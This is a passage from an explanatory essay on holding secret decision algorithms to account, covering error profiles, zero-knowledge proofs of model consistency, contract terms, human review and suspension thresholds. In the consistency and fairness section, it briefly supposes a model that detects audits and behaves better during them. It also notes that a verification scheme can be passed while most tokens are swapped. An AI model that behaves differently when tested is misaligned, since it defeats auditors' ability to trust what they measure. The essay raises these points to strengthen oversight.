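Cofone and Strandburg want a skewed error profile to create a rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure, not to count as proof of discrimination. A court or regulator would assume the decision-maker owes more information unless it can justify the pattern. The decision-maker would first publish its error profile and the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. These figures do not reveal the formula, so they are of little use to a competitor or a cheat. If they look bad and the explanation is unconvincing, the decision-maker would have to disclose more in stages, with the most sensitive material going only to an auditor or a court.

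Some skews are easy to justify. Criminal courts are supposed to let ten guilty people go free rather than punish one innocent person. Cofone and Strandburg argue that denying food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly harms society more than giving them to a family that doesn't, so a benefits system should err towards granting. By that standard, the heating model errs in the wrong direction in the countryside, towards denial. The agency might reply that rural incomes are harder to verify, but it would then have to explain why it could not collect better evidence.

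Decision-makers can also have selfish reasons for a skew. The article cites a finding that 99.4% to 99.9% of predictions by PredPol, a policing program, were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. A police department that buys such a program will complain if the program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say in the purchase.

Cofone and Strandburg also use error profiles to test the reasons for secrecy. A rule that rarely makes mistakes is usually hard to game, because the people who satisfy it actually qualify. There are exceptions, such as when a gang learns that the police watch its hideout and can then move. A rule that often errs in both directions probably contains little innovation worth protecting. It is also suspicious when a designer who tolerates many undeserved grants opposes disclosure for fear of a few more. A mediocre product may have been expensive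 to develop and may still sell well, but that shows only that secrecy is valuable to the vendor. Cofone and Strandburg ask whether it is valuable to society.

Designers would have to calculate the profile, and the agencies or companies using the system would have to obtain and publish it. They would also have to disclose how they estimated the errors and how well the test data represent the people affected. Lacking a profile would count against a decision-maker, and policymakers could ban the system until someone supplied one. Where nobody can establish the right answers, a marked difference in outcomes, such as 62% versus 50%, could be enough to raise the presumption.

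This places a lot of trust in figures from the organization under suspicion, just as the journalists had to trust Amsterdam's totals. An outside body should at least draw the sample and review the cases. The presumption would also apply very often, because groups that differ in eligibility or arrest rates will rarely have equal error rates of every kind. That is tolerable if a good explanation is enough to rebut the presumption, but unequal error rates would be a poor reason to ban a system automatically.

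### Proving that a secret program did not change

An error profile describes many decisions together, so it cannot assure one applicant that the agency applied its usual rule to her. Cryptography can do this without revealing the rule:

1. Before it decides any cases, the agency runs its program and a random secret key through a standard formula, which produces a short string of characters. It publishes the string with a date. This string is a commitment, and it works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the program from it, and the agency can't find another program that would fit it.
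2. For each case, the agency makes similar commitments to the applicant's data and to the result.
3. The agency attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. In this case the statement is that the committed program, run on the committed data, gives the committed result.
4. If a court later orders disclosure, the agency hands over the program and the key. The court runs them through the formula and compares the string with the published one.

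The third step relies on a fact about polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is x¹⁰⁰⁰ can have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. Proof software turns the program's calculation into equations between polynomials. If the agency has cheated on one step of the calculation, the two sides of some equation will differ almost everywhere. A check at a single point, chosen at random from two billion, would miss the cheating at most one time in two million. Real systems use stronger checks, and they mix in random numbers so that no one can work out the program from the values they reveal.

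If Spain had published a commitment for each version of BOSCO, Civio could now check that any code it received was the code used to refuse people in 2018. In the Austrian credit case, one public commitment and a proof for each score would have let CK rule out a made-up formula without seeing other customers' data.

The same tools can make secret government actions more accountable. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for court surveillance orders, which have to stay hidden from the people under investigation. Judges, law enforcement and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that their behaviour is consistent. They also jointly calculate overall statistics while keeping each participant's records private.

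### The cost of proofs for large models

These proofs used to be practical only for small models. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that can prove a secret model meets a particular measure of fairness. For language models, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, present a way to prove how well a secret model does on an auditor's test. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves which text a model produced from a given prompt. Anthropic's FlashProve does something similar while keeping the weights hidden, and *Maverick* (2026) gives its running time:

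| Source | Size of model | What the proof covers | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairZK* | 47 million weights | A measure of fairness | 343 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | The main operations needed for an audit | 131 seconds |
| Solberg | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| *Maverick*, on FlashProve | About 400 billion | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds |

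The times are not directly comparable, because the proofs cover different things and the researchers used different hardware. The times still show that size alone no longer rules out a proof. Solberg estimates that the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. If the heating agency used that model and each application came to 4,096 tokens, proofs for 100,000 applications would cost $6,400. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

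Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Because about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only a single token.

Both systems also require a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. AI companies normally run their models with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and the order of the calculations. In one test, Solberg's whole-number version of a model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to the public, because otherwise its proofs would apply to a different model from the one its customers use.

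*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculations that a company actually runs. But at the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings make the proofs require more computation. The method could catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because that would affect most of the calculation. But it would not protect a heating applicant if the company changed the single word "grant" to "refuse".

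### Consistency and fairness

New York's DNA program, FST, could have passed a proof of consistency in every case. Its undisclosed function discarded data according to a fixed rule, so the committed program would always have produced the reported result. Similarly, if the heating agency's income limit is unlawful, the proof only confirms that the agency applied that limit correctly. It also doesn't check whether the recorded income is true.

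In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the auditor first decides what to measure, such as the difference in a model's average error between two groups. The company then commits to the model before the auditor reveals the test cases, so it can't train the model to do well on them. The company can prove the result without showing anyone the weights.

This improves outcome tests because the auditor no longer has to trust figures the company calculated. But someone still has to choose the measure and the cases. Even if Northpointe had proved that COMPAS's higher-risk label was right about equally often for Black and white defendants, ProPublica's objection about false alarms would have been just as strong. A company could also commit to a model that detects tests and behaves better during them. The proof would be valid but misleading about how the model treats real applicants.

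### Contract terms and bans

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before it buys. Cofone and Strandburg point out that afterwards, the vendor's confidentiality terms can give the agency its own reason for secrecy. They cite the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who notes that governments can write contracts requiring vendors to release information.

A useful contract would address the problems that came up in court. The vendor could promise to provide an error profile for the agency's own applicants and dated copies of every version of the software. It could also agree in advance to let an opposing expert run the software under an ordinary protective order. Such terms might have prevented the dispute in New Jersey's courts over TrueAllele's code.

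Small agencies may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and an agency that prefers secrecy has no reason to enforce them. An applicant usually can't enforce a contract between two other parties, so it would be better for legislators to make the terms compulsory. Access also doesn't guarantee that the buyer will use it well. Rotterdam had the code and data for its own model and still used the model for four years.

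A ban on using unverifiable scores, like the one in Houston's settlement on teacher dismissals, is simpler. But it is hard to enforce if officials can still see the scores, as Wisconsin's judges can. Removing COMPAS scores from presentence reports would be much more reliable than telling judges how not to use them.

### Does human review correct errors?

Agencies often respond to worries about software by having a person make the final decision. This works best when the reviewer has information the software lacks. A clerk who saw that BOSCO had refused a widow could have looked up her status and corrected the result. In Amsterdam, investigators cleared people the model had wrongly flagged, but only after investigating them.

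Other cases are less encouraging. Glenn Rodríguez's parole refusal stood despite the wrong answer on his COMPAS sheet. The judge in Loomis's case was probably not a very independent check on the scores.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, people who got no feedback predicted violent reoffending much less accurately than COMPAS. If they had overruled it whenever they disagreed, they would have been wrong in more than three-quarters of those cases. Judges may do better than these untrained participants. But if the software is usually right, even a good reviewer can add more errors than they correct. Suppose the software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 40 of them but wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions adds 45 new mistakes, bringing the total to 105.

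An agency can measure this by adding files with known errors to the reviewers' work and counting how many they correct, much as AI researchers plant faults in models to test auditors. It should also add files with correct decisions and count how many the reviewers wrongly change. Without such figures, a rule that a person must approve every decision is weak protection. The rule can even remove a protection if a firm has a reviewer who always agrees with the system, and then argues that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply because a person was involved.

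### Stopping a system without understanding it

Someone with the power to suspend a system needs evidence that it is doing harm or that nobody can check it, but not an explanation of how it works. The judges in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation without seeing the model, and Amsterdam stopped Smart Check before anyone had fully explained the pilot's results.

Setting the threshold in advance helps, because nobody yet has a reason to defend the results. The heating agency could decide to stop automatic refusals if the false negative rate in any group exceeds 15%. The countryside's rate of 20% would trigger this. The agency could keep granting allowances automatically, so 1,120 of the 2,000 applicants would get their money without delay. Staff would have to review the other 880 files, which include all 180 wrongful refusals. This would be much less disruptive than shutting the system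 down, though the 100 undeserved grants would still go through.

Suspending an AI system also means someone else has to make the decisions, and they may be no better at it, as Amsterdam's measurements of its caseworkers suggested.

### Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard. They review evidence that people's decisions are often far from transparent, and suspect that critics overestimate how well anyone can explain a human decision. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument from two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent.

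The first premise has a good deal of truth, as New York's poorly explained parole refusals show. The researcher Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people demand more explanation from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported in Young 2022).

The second premise is much weaker. If judges and software are equally opaque, perhaps we should require better explanations for the decisions of both. There are also reasons to hold software to a higher standard. One program can repeat the same mistake in every case, which Spain's Supreme Court called a multiplier effect, whereas a hundred caseworkers are less likely to all make the same mistake. Software is also easier to examine. An auditor can rerun a model with one fact changed, but a caseworker can't forget a file and start again. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh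 also reject a single standard and describe two kinds of situations that call for greater transparency from algorithms.

The comparison with people is also mainly an argument about complexity. A judge may be unable to explain fully how she reached a decision, but no company is keeping her reasons as a trade secret. The difficulty people have in explaining their decisions therefore does not justify Northpointe in withholding weights that it could print on a page.

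The objection is most persuasive when it leads to the same test for human and AI decisions. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' errors as well as the model's, which is how it learned that the caseworkers were biased. If it had measured only the model, it could not have known whether stopping the pilot would make decisions fairer.
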